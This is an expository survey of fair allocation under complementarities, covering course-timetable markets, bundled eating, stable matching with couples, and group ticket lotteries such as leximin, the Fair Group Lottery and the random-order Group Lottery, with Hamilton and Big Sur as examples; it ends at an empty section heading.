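Budish (2011) had already adapted this market to courses in *The combinatorial assignment problem*. Under his rule, students only have to rank timetables. They receive slightly different budgets, and the result is one definite assignment instead of a table of chances. This assignment also exceeds or falls short of some capacities, but his bound applies to the total error, which is the square root of the sum of the squared errors in all courses. With g courses, the bound is proportional to √(min(2s, g) × g), so for s = 5 and more than ten courses, it doubles when the number of courses quadruples.

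Neither bound implies the other. If 100 courses are each four seats over, every course is within the margin for s = 5, but the total error is 40. A bound on the total would allow one course to have most of the error. Nguyen, Teytelboym and Vardi consider a bound for each course more practical, because the designer then knows how many seats to hold back in each.

### Eating bundles instead of objects

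The third rule needs only rankings and is probabilistic serial with bundles in place of single objects. Each agent eats every object in their favourite bundle at speed one. When an object runs out, agents who were eating it switch to their best bundle that is still fully available. Eating lasts one unit of time, and the time an agent spends on a bundle is their probability of receiving it.

Suppose course a has one seat, b has two and c has one. Students 1 and 2 rank the bundles {a, b}, {c}, {b}, in that order. Student 3 wants only one course and prefers c to b.

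| Time | Students 1 and 2 eat | Student 3 eats | Runs out at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/2 | a and b | c | a |
| 1/2 to 2/3 | c | c | c |
| 2/3 to 1 | b | b | b |

Students 1 and 2 each receive {a, b} with probability 1/2, {c} with probability 1/6 and {b} with probability 1/3. Student 3 receives c with probability 2/3 and b with probability 1/3. This table needs no extra seats. A fair coin toss decides which of students 1 and 2 gets both a and b. Student 3 then gets c with probability 2/3 and b otherwise, and the remaining student gets whichever of b and c student 3 did not. But in the earlier example of three students who each want a different pair of three workshops, the rule gives each student their pair with probability 1/2, and some outcomes need an extra place.

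The table is always ordinally efficient, and it is envy-free in the same sense as under probabilistic serial, with bundles in place of objects.

Some earlier extensions of probabilistic serial compare lotteries one object at a time, which can favor a lottery that the agent likes less. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, an agent values two copies of a at 6, one copy each of a and b at 5, and two copies of b at 2. The first lottery gives two copies of a or two of b, with equal probability. The second gives one of each with probability 0.99 and two copies of b otherwise. The first lottery gives more copies of a on average, but its expected value is 4, compared with 4.97 for the second.

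Under bundled eating, an agent can sometimes gain by reporting a false ranking, but the resulting lottery is never better for every set of values consistent with their true ranking. The possible gain approaches zero as the supplies and the numbers of agents of each type grow in proportion. For any ε > 0, in a large enough market, no misreport raises an agent's chance of receiving any given bundle or a better one by more than ε.

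The proof shows that bundled eating and random priority approach the same chances in the limit, and agents never gain by misreporting under random priority. Che and Kojima's proof for single objects does not carry over directly, because there agents keep eating an object until it is gone, but with bundles they may stop and start again, as with course b in the example between times 1/2 and 2/3. The two rules can also coincide exactly in small markets. *Random Assignments of Bundles* (Chatterji and Liu, 2018) proves this for preferences that satisfy a condition it calls essential monotonicity.

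*Assigning Course Schedules* (2018) considers bundled eating practical for large universities because it needs no prices or budgets and runs in polynomial time. Packages there typically contain three or four tutor groups of about 30 seats each, so a group exceeds its capacity by at most two or three seats, or 10 per cent. *Constrained Serial Rule on the Full Preference Domain* (2020) extends the approach to students who are indifferent between some timetables, with the same margin of s − 1.

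### Envy after the draw

An envy-free table can still lead to a very unequal result, in which one student gets all the popular courses and another gets none. Nguyen, Teytelboym and Vardi address this with a market in which budgets are random. Prices keep average demand from exceeding supply and stay the same in every outcome of the draw.

For example, suppose two students both prefer course a to course b, and each course has one seat. Course a costs two tokens and course b costs one. Each student has a budget of one or two tokens with equal probability, so each has a half chance of each course. The designer can avoid conflicts by always giving two tokens to one student and one to the other.

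If all students have the same distribution of budgets, nobody envies another's lottery. If the largest possible budget is also at most s/(s − 1) times the smallest, where s is the most objects a student can receive, any envy after the draw disappears when one suitable object is removed from the envied bundle. For students who take up to five courses, the largest budget can be up to 25 per cent above the smallest.

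To see why, suppose a student would prefer another student's timetable of t courses no matter which course was removed from it. Each of the t reduced timetables must then cost more than the student's budget, which is at least b. Each course appears in t − 1 of the reduced timetables, so the full timetable costs more than bt/(t − 1). This is at least bs/(s − 1), the largest possible budget, so nobody could have afforded the full timetable.

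Nguyen, Teytelboym and Vardi compare several rules that use only rankings:

| Rule | Ordinally efficient | No envy before the draw | Envy after the draw limited to one object | When truthful reporting is best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random priority | No | No | No | Always |
| Budish (2011) | No | No | Yes | Approximately, in large markets |
| Bundled eating | Yes | Yes | No | Approximately, in large markets |
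| Random budgets | Yes | Yes | Yes | Approximately, in large markets |

Budish's rule fails the first two tests because it computes new prices for each small change in the budgets. When everyone wants just one object, it amounts to random priority, with people choosing in order of their budgets.

A variant of the random-budget market gives a stronger guarantee against lying. The designer rounds the reported mix of types to a point on a randomly placed grid and computes prices for that point. One false report rarely changes the point, and therefore the prices, and at fixed prices an agent does best by telling the truth. As the market grows, the probability that truthful reporting is optimal for every agent at once approaches one. A coarser grid lets fewer agents influence prices, but the prices fit the market less accurately.

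### When no extra places are available

The designer can also apply an eating rule directly to the tables of chances that lotteries over feasible assignments can produce. In Aziz and Brandl (2022), *The vigilant eating rule*, each agent raises their guaranteed chance of a favourite outcome until raising it further would conflict with the constraints or with someone else's guarantee, then moves to their next-best outcome. The result is ordinally efficient among the feasible tables, and it treats agents with identical preferences and constraints equally if mixtures of feasible tables are also feasible. Under some constraints, agents may still envy one another.

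Echenique and colleagues propose a rule that always gives feasible outcomes and is approximately truthful in large markets. The designer first describes a benchmark market by the share of agents of each type and the supply per agent, then finds an efficient, envy-free table for it and the welfare weights that support that table. In the actual market, the rule takes the feasible lotteries with the highest weighted welfare and selects the one closest to the benchmark table.

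For any ε, both envy and the gain from misreporting are at most ε if the market is large enough and close enough to the benchmark. This holds however the other agents arrive at their reports. But the designer has to know roughly what the market will look like before anyone reports.

### Envy-freeness and group size

Envy-freeness compares bundles and does not by itself give large and small groups equal chances of success. The two requirements already differ in the example with the single person, two couples and three tickets. Suppose each group counts as one agent and values success at 1. A couple has no use for one ticket, while the single person would be equally happy with one or two.

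| Rule | Single person's chance | Each couple's chance |
|---|---|---|
| Welfare maximisation, equal weights | 1 | 1/2 |
| Market, equal budgets | 1 | 1/2 |
| Vigilant eating, feasible lotteries only | 1 | 1/2 |
| Bundled eating | 3/5 | 3/5 |

Maximising welfare favours the single person because they need only one ticket, while a couple needs two. In the market, each group has a budget of 1 and the price of a ticket is 1, so the single person can buy a ticket outright but a couple can buy only a 1/2 chance of two tickets. Under vigilant eating, the couples stop at a probability of 1/2 because two couples can never win at the same time, while the single person continues to 1.

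Under bundled eating, the three groups eat five tickets per unit of time, so the three tickets run out at time 3/5. The lottery sometimes needs a fourth ticket. The groups have equal chances only because everyone wants the same kind of ticket. If the single person would also accept a ticket for another show, that person could keep eating after the couples had to stop.

All four tables are envy-free. The couples do not envy the single person's certain ticket, because one ticket is worthless to them.

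The designer can correct for group size by changing the budgets. If every person, rather than every group, has a budget of 1, a ticket costs 5/3 and each group can afford a 3/5 chance. Nguyen, Teytelboym and Vardi cite a real market with unequal budgets, in which American food banks receive token currency according to the number of people they serve.

Adjusting the weights in the linear program is less reliable. If each couple has weight 2, total welfare equals the number of tickets used, so every envy-free table that uses all three tickets is optimal. These tables range from giving everyone 3/5 to giving the single person 1 and each couple 1/2. The program therefore has more than one solution, and the proof of truthfulness does not cover this case.

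### Couples and hospitals

In course allocation, only the students choose. In a hospital match, doctors and hospitals rank each other, so the designer has to satisfy both sides. The matching has to be stable, meaning that no doctor and hospital would both prefer each other to their assigned matches. A stable matching may not exist when some doctors apply as couples.

Nguyen and Vohra use an example that Alvin Roth published in 1984. Two hospitals have one post each. Doctors 1 and 2 are a couple who want posts at hospitals 1 and 2, respectively, or nothing. Doctor 3 is single and prefers hospital 1 to hospital 2. Hospital 1 prefers doctor 1 to doctor 3, while hospital 2 prefers doctor 3 to doctor 2.

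- If the couple have the posts, hospital 2 would rather hire doctor 3, who has none.
- If doctor 3 is at hospital 2, hospital 1 is empty and doctor 3 would rather go there.
- If doctor 3 is at hospital 1, the couple can take both posts, because hospital 1 prefers doctor 1 and hospital 2 is empty.

Leaving both posts empty is not stable either.

The American residency match has nevertheless always found a matching that was stable for the reported preferences, according to Nguyen and Vohra's 2016 draft. About 20,000 graduates took part each year, and couples made up 5 to 10 per cent. Elsewhere the share has been as high as 40 per cent, and the draft cites evidence that the American algorithm often fails when there are many couples. Ashlagi, Braverman and Hassidim explain part of this pattern in *Stability in large matching markets with complementarities*. In large random markets, a stable matching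 very probably exists if the number of couples grows more slowly than the market. If the number of couples grows in proportion to the market, the probability that no stable matching exists does not shrink to zero.

Nguyen and Vohra therefore change the capacities slightly. They start from a table of fractional assignments that is itself stable. For every possible assignment, this table has a doctor, couple or hospital involved whose capacity is already full, with nothing they like less than that assignment. A result called Scarf's lemma guarantees that such a table exists. In Roth's example, the table gives the couple half of their two posts and doctor 3 half of each post. No further change is possible:

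- The couple cannot get more, because hospital 2 is full and prefers doctor 3.
- Doctor 3 cannot get more of hospital 1, because that hospital is full and prefers doctor 1.
- Doctor 3 has no reason to want more of hospital 2, because doctor 3 is fully placed and likes hospital 1 better.

Iterative rounding then turns the table into a definite matching. For example, if hospital 1 gains a second post, it can take doctors 1 and 3 while doctor 2 goes to hospital 2, which gives every doctor their first choice.

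The lottery theorem alone would not be enough, because it preserves the chances in any table, including unstable ones. Nguyen and Vohra need to start with a stable table and round it without undoing its stability. The rounding may use only assignments with a positive share in the table, and any doctor or couple who is fully placed in the table must remain placed.

Second, the lottery theorem limits only the excess. An empty post can also make a matching unstable, because a doctor who prefers that hospital could take it. If the rounding sends a full hospital fewer doctors than before, the designer has to remove the unfilled posts. The method therefore has to limit the shortfall as well as the excess.

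The rounding drops one capacity constraint at a time, as it does for bundles. In the appendix to *Near-Feasible Stable Matching with Couples*, Nguyen and Vohra describe a version in which the designer can drop a hospital's constraint when its fractional assignments would fill at most three posts if all were carried out. The shares of these assignments add up to exactly one or two posts. Carrying out all of them therefore fills at most two posts more than that total, and carrying out none fills at most two fewer.

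A counting argument shows that the rounding can always continue. For each fractional assignment, a hospital gets a quarter of a token for every post the assignment would fill there. A hospital whose constraint cannot be dropped has at least four such posts and so gets a full token. The argument fails if the limit of three is lowered, so a better bound would need a different proof.

The bounds improved between versions:

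| Version | Largest change at any hospital | Change in the total number of posts |
|---|---|---|
| Working paper (2014), first result | 3 | No decrease; no fixed limit on the increase |
| Working paper (2014), second result | 4 | Between 0 and +9 |
| Draft (2016) | 3 | Between 0 and +9 |
| Nguyen and Vohra, published version (2018) | 2 | Between 0 and +4 |

None of these bounds depends on the size of the market or the share of couples. Four more posts would hardly matter nationally, since the United States had about 30,000 first-year posts in 2014, but they could matter a good deal to a small hospital, as some internal medicine programmes had only four. However, small programmes tend to be in rural areas, and couples usually apply in cities, where they can find two posts close together. A version of the rounding leaves capacities unchanged at hospitals where no couple applies.

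The fractional table can also be the target of a lottery. Nguyen and Vohra prove that it is the average of matchings that are stable for slightly changed capacities. Each hospital's capacity changes by at most two, and the total exceeds supply by at most four. In Roth's example, the lottery can be a fair coin toss. On heads, hospital 1 has two posts and all three doctors are placed as before. On tails, hospital 1 has no posts, doctor 3 goes to hospital 2 and the couple get nothing. Each hospital has one post on average, but the total is three on heads and one on tails. The guarantee that the total never falls applies only to the single matching that the rounding selects, not to every outcome of this lottery.

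The method has two further limits. No fast algorithm is known for finding the starting table in every case, although Nguyen and Vohra point out that the Wharton School has used a course allocation system that relies on a similarly difficult computation. The model also assumes that hospitals rank individual doctors but not pairs. If a couple want to work at the same hospital, the method judges them by the lower-ranked partner, so the hospital may get its second and third choices even if it would have preferred a couple ranked first and fourth.

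### Siblings and refugee families

Nguyen and colleagues name the assignment of siblings to schools as an application of their theorem. Parents who want all their children at one school can be treated as an agent whose bundles are sets of places at a single school. If each family applies for at most three children at once, no school exceeds its capacity by more than two pupils.

The margin is larger if schools also rank pupils and the matching has to be stable. Nguyen and Vohra (2014), in *Near Feasible Stable Matchings with Complementarities*, prove that for bundles of up to s places, changing each capacity by at most 2s − 1 is enough. Alternatively, the designer can allow changes of up to 2s and limit the increase in total capacity to (2s + 1)s − 1. For groups of up to three siblings, the first result means that each school's capacity may change by up to five places in either direction.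 The published improvement to two places applies to couples.

Nguyen, Teytelboym and Vardi put the largest bundle for refugee resettlement at about six, the same as for courses. The lottery could then exceed each limit on a town's capacity by up to five places. To rule this out in advance, a town would have to reserve five places, which is a tenth of its capacity if it has 50 places and half if it has ten.

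## Equal chances for groups of unequal size

When all places are alike, the reserve is s − 1 places, deducted once from the total, and a designer can judge a lottery by each group's chance of getting in. It is less obvious what those chances should be. If two couples and a single person enter a lottery for three tickets, and the couples are treated alike, each couple can have at most a 1/2 chance, but the single person's chance could be anything from 0 to 1.

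### The ticket model

Arnosti and Bonet consider k identical tickets and n people divided into m groups, where n > k. A person succeeds if their group receives at least as many tickets as it has members, and extra tickets add nothing. The organiser can identify each person and so reject duplicate applications, but does not know who belongs to which group.

They define *efficiency* as the expected number of successful people divided by k, which is the average share of the tickets that serve complete groups. Unused tickets lower it, and so do tickets that go to half a couple or to a group that already has enough. *Fairness* is the lowest success probability divided by the highest, so it equals 1 when everyone has the same chance. Here are four lotteries for the single person, two couples and three tickets:

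| Lottery | Single person | Each couple | Efficiency | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single person always wins, with one couple at random | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| One coin chooses a couple, another decides whether the single person wins | 1/2 | 1/2 | 5/6 | 1 |
| One ticket in reserve | 2/5 | 2/5 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Three of the five people at random | 3/5 | 3/10 | 3/5 | 1/2 |

Giving every group the same chance of success also divides the tickets evenly among people, on average. If each group succeeds with probability p and receives tickets only when it succeeds, it uses an average of p tickets per member, whatever its size.

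### Weaker standards

Arnosti and Bonet compare this standard with two others. *Equal treatment of equals* requires equal chances only for groups of the same size. All four lotteries in the table satisfy it, because it does not restrict how a couple's chances compare with a single person's.

*Group envy-freeness* requires that no group would have a better chance with the tickets another group receives. It neither implies equal chances of success nor follows from them. Suppose a single person gets one ticket with probability 1/10 and otherwise none, while a couple get two tickets with probability 1/10 and otherwise one. Both succeed with probability 1/10, but the single person would always succeed with the couple's tickets. Now suppose the single person and the couple each get one ticket with probability 1/10 and otherwise none. Neither envies the other, but the couple never succeed because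 they need two tickets.

Both examples depend on giving a couple a single ticket. If every group receives either a full set of tickets or none, equal chances of success rule out envy, because a larger group is no more likely to get tickets and a smaller group's tickets would be too few. Envy-freeness still does not imply equal chances. It then requires only that no group has a lower chance than a larger one, so large groups can be at any disadvantage to smaller ones.

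### Leximin

Equal success can require an organiser to withhold a ticket that nobody else could use. In the example, whenever one couple wins, one ticket is left over, and the other couple cannot use it. Always giving that ticket to the single person raises efficiency from 5/6 to 1 and leaves each couple's chance at 1/2. This is an improvement if the aim is to make each group's chance as high as possible, but not if the aim is to prevent people from doubling their chances by coming alone.

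Under the *leximin* standard, the ticket should be given away. Leximin maximises the lowest chance of any group, then the second-lowest without reducing the lowest, and so on. *Fair and Truthful Giveaway Lotteries* (Arbiv and Aumann, 2022) applies it to events where each group is admitted or refused as a whole.

One of their examples is the McNeil River sanctuary, which admits ten visitors a day, chosen by lottery, to watch brown bears. Suppose five couples and two families of five apply. A common procedure takes the groups in random order and skips any that no longer fits. Each couple gets in with probability 0.55 and each family with probability 0.38, and two thirds of the time one place stays empty. Flipping a coin to admit either all five couples or both families would fill every place and give everyone a 1/2 chance.

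In general, Arbiv and Aumann find a leximin lottery with a series of linear programs:

1. Consider all lotteries over sets of groups that fit, and find the highest chance that every group not yet settled can have at the same time.
2. Settle the largest of these groups at that chance.
3. Repeat with the remaining groups, keeping the settled chances fixed.

In the running example, this fixes each couple's chance at 1/2 and then the single person's at 1. Starting with the largest group is safe because there is always a leximin lottery in which no group has a better chance than a smaller one. If a larger group did have a better chance, the smaller group could replace it in some of the winning sets, which would still fit, until the two had exchanged chances.

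Each program has an unknown for every set of groups that fits, and there may be exponentially many such sets. Arbiv and Aumann therefore apply the ellipsoid method to the dual program, which has roughly one unknown per group. To find a violated constraint, the method has to solve a *knapsack problem*, in which each group has a value and the goal is to choose the most valuable set that fits into k places. Solving this problem takes time polynomial in the numbers of groups and places.

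That is fast enough for most events. But Hartman, Aumann and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing Leximin Fairness to Utilitarian Optimization*, note that the running time grows with k itself, not just with the number of digits in k. They give a method that avoids this limitation and comes as close to leximin as the designer wants. It needs only a routine that approximately solves the knapsack problem. They leave open whether the resulting lotteries still discourage false reports, as exact leximin lotteries do.

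### How many places a leximin lottery fills

A leximin lottery fills on average at least half as many places as the largest set of groups that fits. It uses only sets to which no further group can be added. Any two different such sets need more than k places in total, because otherwise all their groups would fit together. So at most one such set fills half the places or fewer.

The lottery cannot choose that set with probability above 1/2. If it did, every group outside the set would have a chance below 1/2. Shifting some probability to other sets would raise those groups' chances and still leave everyone in the set with at least 1/2. If the set has t people, every other set fills more than k − t places, so the average number of places filled is at least k/2.

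Arbiv and Aumann also prove that no rule that maximises the lowest chance can guarantee filling more than half as many places as could be filled. Suppose 99 groups of 51 people and one group of 100 apply for 100 places. No two groups fit together, so giving each group a chance of 1/100 maximises the lowest chance. The lottery then fills about 51.5 places on average, although the group of 100 would fill them all.

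### False groups

A rule that fills as many places as possible gives people a reason to misreport their groups. Suppose a family of five and two families of three apply for ten places. The rule admits the family of five and one family of three, so each family of three has a 1/2 chance. If the two families of three register as one family of six, they are certain to get places, but only six places are filled instead of eight.

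Arbiv and Aumann prove that their leximin rule is *group strategy-proof*: no collection of families can regroup its members so that every family involved benefits, even by adding outsiders to their groups. In the running example, suppose one couple registers as two single people. Everyone's chance is then 3/5, but the two partners win together only when the other couple loses, which has probability 2/5. Had they registered as a couple, their probability of winning together would have been 1/2.

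The proof is by contradiction. If all the cheating families gained, some honest family must have lost, because otherwise the new lottery would be better by the leximin standard than the one for the true groups. Arbiv and Aumann show that every false group must be smaller than the largest honest family that lost and have a better chance than it does. Mixing a little of the original lottery into the new one would therefore help this family at the expense only of groups that are better off. So the new lottery was not leximin for the reported groups, contrary to its definition.

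A stronger requirement, *strong group strategy-proofness*, also rules out schemes in which one participant gains and no other participant loses. No leximin rule can satisfy it. In Arbiv and Aumann's example, groups of 9, 8, 5, 5, 4, 4, 2 and 1 apply for ten places. The following lottery is leximin, with the two groups in the last row drawn at random from those of their size:

| Sizes of the winning groups | Probability |
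|---|---|
| 9 and 1 | 1/4 |
| 8 and 2 | 1/4 |
| 5 and 5 | 1/6 |
| 4, 4 and 2 | 1/6 |
| 5, 4 and 1 | 1/6 |

The couple and the single person each have a chance of 5/12, and everyone else has 1/4. Arbiv and Aumann give 3/8 instead of 5/12, slightly below the true optimum, but this does not affect their conclusion.

Suppose the groups of 5 and 4 now register as two groups of nine to help the single person. There are then three groups of nine and one of eight, and no two of these fit together, so each wins with probability 1/4. A group of nine leaves one place, which only the single person can take, so the single person's chance rises to 3/4. The groups that helped still have 1/4, and the couple's chance falls to 1/4.

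Invented groups can also distort a leximin lottery. If a family of three and a single person apply for three places, each has a 1/2 chance. Suppose the single person also registers two fictitious couples. No two of the three larger groups fit together, so leximin gives the family and each couple a 1/3 chance. The single person fits alongside either couple and so wins with probability 2/3. An organiser who uses leximin therefore has to check that the people on the list exist and want to come.

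### The Fair Group Lottery

Arnosti and Bonet keep equal success as the standard. Their *Fair Group Lottery* combines it with the theorem of Nguyen and colleagues:

1. Everyone names the members of their group. A group is valid only if all its members give the same list.
2. The organiser sets aside s − 1 tickets.
3. Every group receives the same target probability, (k − s + 1)/n.
4. The organiser decomposes these probabilities into a lottery over sets of winning groups and draws one set.

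The reserve keeps every outcome within the supply. On average, the lottery uses n × (k − s + 1)/n = k − s + 1 tickets, so its efficiency is:

(k − s + 1)/k = 1 − (s − 1)/k = 1 − κ.

The formula always gives an achievable chance, but often not the highest one, as with the 2/5 in the running example. For the couples and families at McNeil River, it gives (10 − 5 + 1)/20 = 3/10, although 1/2 is possible.

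The first of Arbiv and Aumann's linear programs finds the best equal chance. It maximises the lowest chance, p, and may leave some groups with more. If a group has a chance q above p, the organiser can lower it to p by cancelling the group's win with probability 1 − p/q. Every outcome still fits, because cancelling a win only frees places. The best equal chance is therefore the lowest chance in a leximin lottery. It lies between (k − s + 1)/n and k/n, so an organiser loses little by using the formula when κ is small.

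### Why no better guarantee is possible

For the single person and two couples, the best fair lottery has an efficiency of 5/6, well above 1 − κ = 2/3. This advantage disappears as more couples apply. Suppose 100 couples and one single person apply for the three tickets. Only one couple can win at a time, so some couple has a chance of at most 1/100. If chances are equal, the single person's chance is also at most 1/100. Whenever the single person loses, at least one ticket goes unused, so the efficiency is at most 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/100 = 0.67.

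Allowing some unfairness barely raises the efficiency, which is at most 0.70 even if the single person may have ten times the chance of the least fortunate couple. All three tickets are used every time only if the single person always wins. The leximin lottery ensures this, which gives the single person 100 times a couple's chance of winning.

To prove the general result, Arnosti and Bonet let one group of s − 1 people compete with m − 1 groups of size s for k = rs − 1 tickets. Let u be the smaller group's chance, and suppose that the lowest chance is at least ε times the highest.

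- All r large groups together would need rs tickets, one more than there are, so at most r − 1 of them can win. Some large group therefore has a chance of at most (r − 1)/(m − 1).
- By the fairness condition, u is at most (r − 1)/(ε(m − 1)).
- If the small group wins along with r − 1 large ones, they use s(r − 1) + s − 1 = k tickets, which is all of them. If the small group loses, at least s − 1 tickets go to waste.
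- The efficiency is therefore at most 1 − (1 − u)κ = 1 − κ + uκ.

As the number of large groups grows, with r, s and ε fixed, u approaches zero and the bound approaches 1 − κ. So for any ε > 0, there are cases in which no lottery has both a fairness of at least ε and an efficiency of at least 1 − κ + ε. A designer who wants an efficiency guarantee above 1 − κ in all cases must accept that in some cases a small group will have a far better chance than a large one.

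### Hamilton and Big Sur

In real lotteries, κ is usually small. *The 'Hamilton' Lottery Odds Are Depressing*, by Schremph, reports that in 2016 the Broadway musical *Hamilton* offered 21 cheap tickets a day in an online lottery that about 10,000 people entered. Winners could buy one or two tickets. With s = 2, a Fair Group Lottery holds back one ticket, so κ = 1/21 and the efficiency is 95 per cent. If n is 10,000, as Arnosti and Bonet assume, everyone's chance is 0.20 per cent, compared with 0.21 per cent if no ticket were wasted. The true n would be larger if many entrants had a companion who did not enter, but κ would be the same.

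The organiser may not need the reserve. With an odd number of tickets and groups of one or two, no ticket is wasted as long as an odd number of single people win. Suppose the 10,000 people consist of 2,000 single people and 4,000 couples. The organiser could draw 3 single people and 9 couples with probability 0.4, and 5 single people and 8 couples with probability 0.6. On average, 4.2 single people and 8.4 couples win, so everyone has a chance of exactly 0.21 per cent. The same approach works whenever single people make up at least one in 21 of the applicants. If their share is smaller, avoiding waste would still require at least one of them to win every time, which would give single people an advantage.

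*Hamilton*'s lotteries have since grown. Playbill's *Hamilton's #Ham4Ham Lottery Will Resume for Broadway Production* reports 46 tickets per performance when the show reopened in New York in September 2021. Broadway in Chicago's *#Ham4Ham Lottery Details* lists at least 36 for the 2026 Chicago run, with up to two per winner. One reserved ticket is 2 per cent of the New York supply and at most 3 per cent of Chicago's.

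The Big Sur Marathon had larger groups but many more places. The Big Sur Marathon Foundation's *2019 Official Results Book* (2019) announced five free drawings for the 2020 race, including one for groups of up to 15. In the group drawing, according to Arnosti and Bonet, 236 of 1,296 applications succeeded, or 18.2 per cent. Reserving 14 of the 702 places would give an efficiency of 98 per cent. If the unsuccessful groups were similar in size to the successful ones, the reserve would have lowered the success rate to about 17.8 per cent.

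There were probably fewer real groups than applications. The organisers asked each group to let one leader enter for everyone, but the winners in 2019 included two teams called "Taylor's", a "What the Hill?" and a "What the Hill?!". Arnosti and Bonet take this as evidence that some groups entered more than once and won more places than they needed. A Fair Group Lottery prevents this by requiring every member to name the whole group. The group drawing seems to have ended, since the Big Sur Marathon Foundation lists a single random drawing for the 2027 race and no category for groups.

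### When honesty pays, and what stands in the way

In a Fair Group Lottery, naming one's true group is a *dominant strategy* (best whatever others do), as long as the group cannot influence the total number of tickets awarded, T. Every registered group succeeds with probability T/n. If a group splits up, each part has the same chance as before, and the whole group succeeds only if all the parts do. If it adds outsiders, n cannot fall, so its chance cannot improve.

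The condition matters because the size of the reserve depends on the largest group. Suppose a party of four and two single people apply for four tickets. The organiser sets aside three tickets, and everyone's chance is 1/6. If the party registers as two couples, the organiser sets aside only one ticket, and everyone's chance becomes 3/6. One lottery with these chances flips a coin to choose either both couples or both single people, and if the organiser uses it, the whole party gets tickets half the time. An organiser can remove the incentive to split by basing the reserve on a published limit on group size, such as Big Sur's 15, instead of the largest group that applies.

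Arnosti and Bonet see practical objections even when groups are honest. Applicants have to name everyone in advance, which is wasted effort for those who lose, and someone has to check the winners' identities against the list. They also consider the lottery hard to compute, although dependent rounding largely removes this difficulty when the tickets are identical.

Making the draw easy to follow is harder. Organisers can put groups in a random order by drawing slips of paper or ping-pong balls in front of the applicants. Applicants may trust a draw they can watch more than a list of computed probabilities.

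A decomposition also produces a set of winners but no next group in line, which is a problem if winners do not claim their tickets or more tickets become available after the draw. Suppose the single person and one couple win, and the couple then withdraw. Offering their two tickets to the other couple raises that couple's overall chance above the single person's, but leaving the tickets unused lowers efficiency below the guarantee.

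Arnosti and Bonet therefore expect the Fair Group Lottery to suit only sophisticated, trusted institutions that care above all about fairness and whose winners rarely withdraw. For most other cases they recommend serving the groups in random order, which is slightly less fair but always leaves a next group to call if a winner withdraws.

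## Random orders of groups

An organiser who serves groups in random order needs neither a table of probabilities nor a decomposition. This procedure is random priority with groups in place of people, and New York City uses it to allocate affordable housing. Its fairness depends on whether the organiser ends the lottery when a group needs more tickets than are left, or skips that group and tries the next one.

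### Ending at the first group that does not fit

The *Group Lottery* of Arnosti and Bonet takes the first approach. Everyone names their group, as in the Fair Group Lottery, and the organiser puts the groups in a uniformly random order and gives each in turn one ticket per member. Under the *stopping rule*, if a group has more members than there are tickets left, it gets nothing and the lottery ends, even if a later group would fit.

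For the single person, couples A and B, and three tickets, there are six equally likely orders:

| Order | Winners | Tickets used |
|---|---|---|
| Single, A, B | Single and A | 3 |
| Single, B, A | Single and B | 3 |
| A, single, B | A and single | 3 |
| B, single, A | B and single | 3 |
| A, B, single | A | 2 |
| B, A, single | B | 2 |

The single person wins with probability 2/3 and each couple with probability 1/2, so fairness (the lowest chance divided by the highest) is 3/4. The winners use an average of 8/3 of the 3 tickets, so efficiency is 8/9.

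The group that ends the lottery has at most s members and needs more tickets than remain, so at most s − 1 tickets are left over. This holds for every order, so efficiency is always at least 1 − κ.

Arnosti and Bonet also prove that fairness is at least 1 − 2κ. A smaller group is never less likely to win than a larger one. If the larger group wins in some order, then the smaller group wins when the two swap places, because either it has the same groups ahead of it as the larger one had, or it is among a set of groups that all fit. So it is enough to compare the largest group with the smallest.

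To find the chance that a group with w members wins, put the other m − 1 groups in random order and then insert the group at random in one of the m possible places. It wins if at most k − w people are ahead of it. Let τ be the number of other groups, counted from the front, needed for their total size to reach the target k − w + 1. The group wins in exactly τ of the m places, so its chance is E[τ]/m, where E is the average over all orders of the other groups. In the running example, the single person's target is 3, which always takes both couples to reach, so τ = 2 and the chance is 2/3. A couple's target is 2. If the other couple comes before the single person, it reaches the target alone and τ = 1. Otherwise, both the single person and the other couple are needed and τ = 2. The average of τ is 3/2, so the chance is 1/2.

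Probabilists call τ a *hitting time*. If the groups have average size μ, it should take about t/μ of them to reach a total of t. Arnosti and Bonet confirm this with the bounds

1 + (t − s)/μ ≤ E[τ(t)] ≤ (t + s − 1)/μ.

The upper bound uses the fact that the total is at most t + s − 1 when it first reaches t. If the draws were independent, the expected total would be μ times the expected number of draws, and the bound would follow. Because each group can be drawn only once, the proof instead uses the average size of the groups not yet drawn, which has expectation μ even when the stopping point depends on earlier draws. The lower bound comes from reading the order backwards. If the list has N people, the group that brings the total to t counting from the front also brings it to N − t + 1 counting from the back.

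The proof also needs the inequality E[τ(t + u)] ≤ E[τ(t)] + E[τ(u)]. In any order, we look at the groups that come before the total reaches t + u. The first τ(t) of them have at least t people in total, so the remaining groups have fewer than u. If we reverse the order of all these groups, the remaining groups come first, so the hitting time for u in the new order is greater than the number of remaining groups. Reversal pairs up the possible orders, so averaging over all orders gives the inequality.

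A smallest group with w members has a target that is s − w higher than a largest group's. By the two facts together, the higher target adds at most (2s − w − 1)/μ to the hitting time, while the largest group's own hitting time is at least (k − 2s + 1 + μ)/μ. Here μ is the average size of the groups other than the largest one. (The two groups have slightly different lists of rivals, but this only helps the larger group.) The ratio of the two chances is therefore at least

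(k − 2s + 1 + μ)/(k − w + μ) ≥ 1 − (2s − w − 1)/k ≥ 1 − 2κ.

The running example belongs to a family of examples that come arbitrarily close to this bound. Suppose a single person and m − 1 couples apply for 2r − 1 tickets. The single person wins if they are in one of the first r places, which has probability r/m. A couple wins if it is among the first r − 1 couples, which has probability (r − 1)/(m − 1). As the number of couples grows, the ratio of a couple's chance to the single person's approaches 1 − 1/r. The guaranteed ratio is 1 − 2/(2r − 1). With 21 tickets, as at *Hamilton* in 2016, the limit is 0.909 and the guarantee is 0.905.

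### Why groups report truthfully

In the Group Lottery, naming one's true group is the only dominant strategy. For any fixed order of the other groups, an honest group wins if it comes before a certain cutoff, after which too few tickets remain for all its members. If the group registers in two parts, both parts must come before the same cutoff. Each part does so with the same probability as the honest group, so the probability that both do is no higher. Adding an outsider does not help either, because the larger group needs more tickets and so has an earlier cutoff.

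The same comparison applies when two groups register as one. The merged group wins only if its place in the order is early enough to leave room for both groups. If they had registered separately, each would have won from any such place, even with the other already ahead of it, so merging helps neither group.

This assumes that a group gets no value from an incomplete set of tickets. Arnosti and Bonet conjecture that the guarantees also hold if partial sets have some value, provided each further ticket adds at least as much as the one before until the set is complete, and extra tickets add nothing.

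### Skipping groups that do not fit

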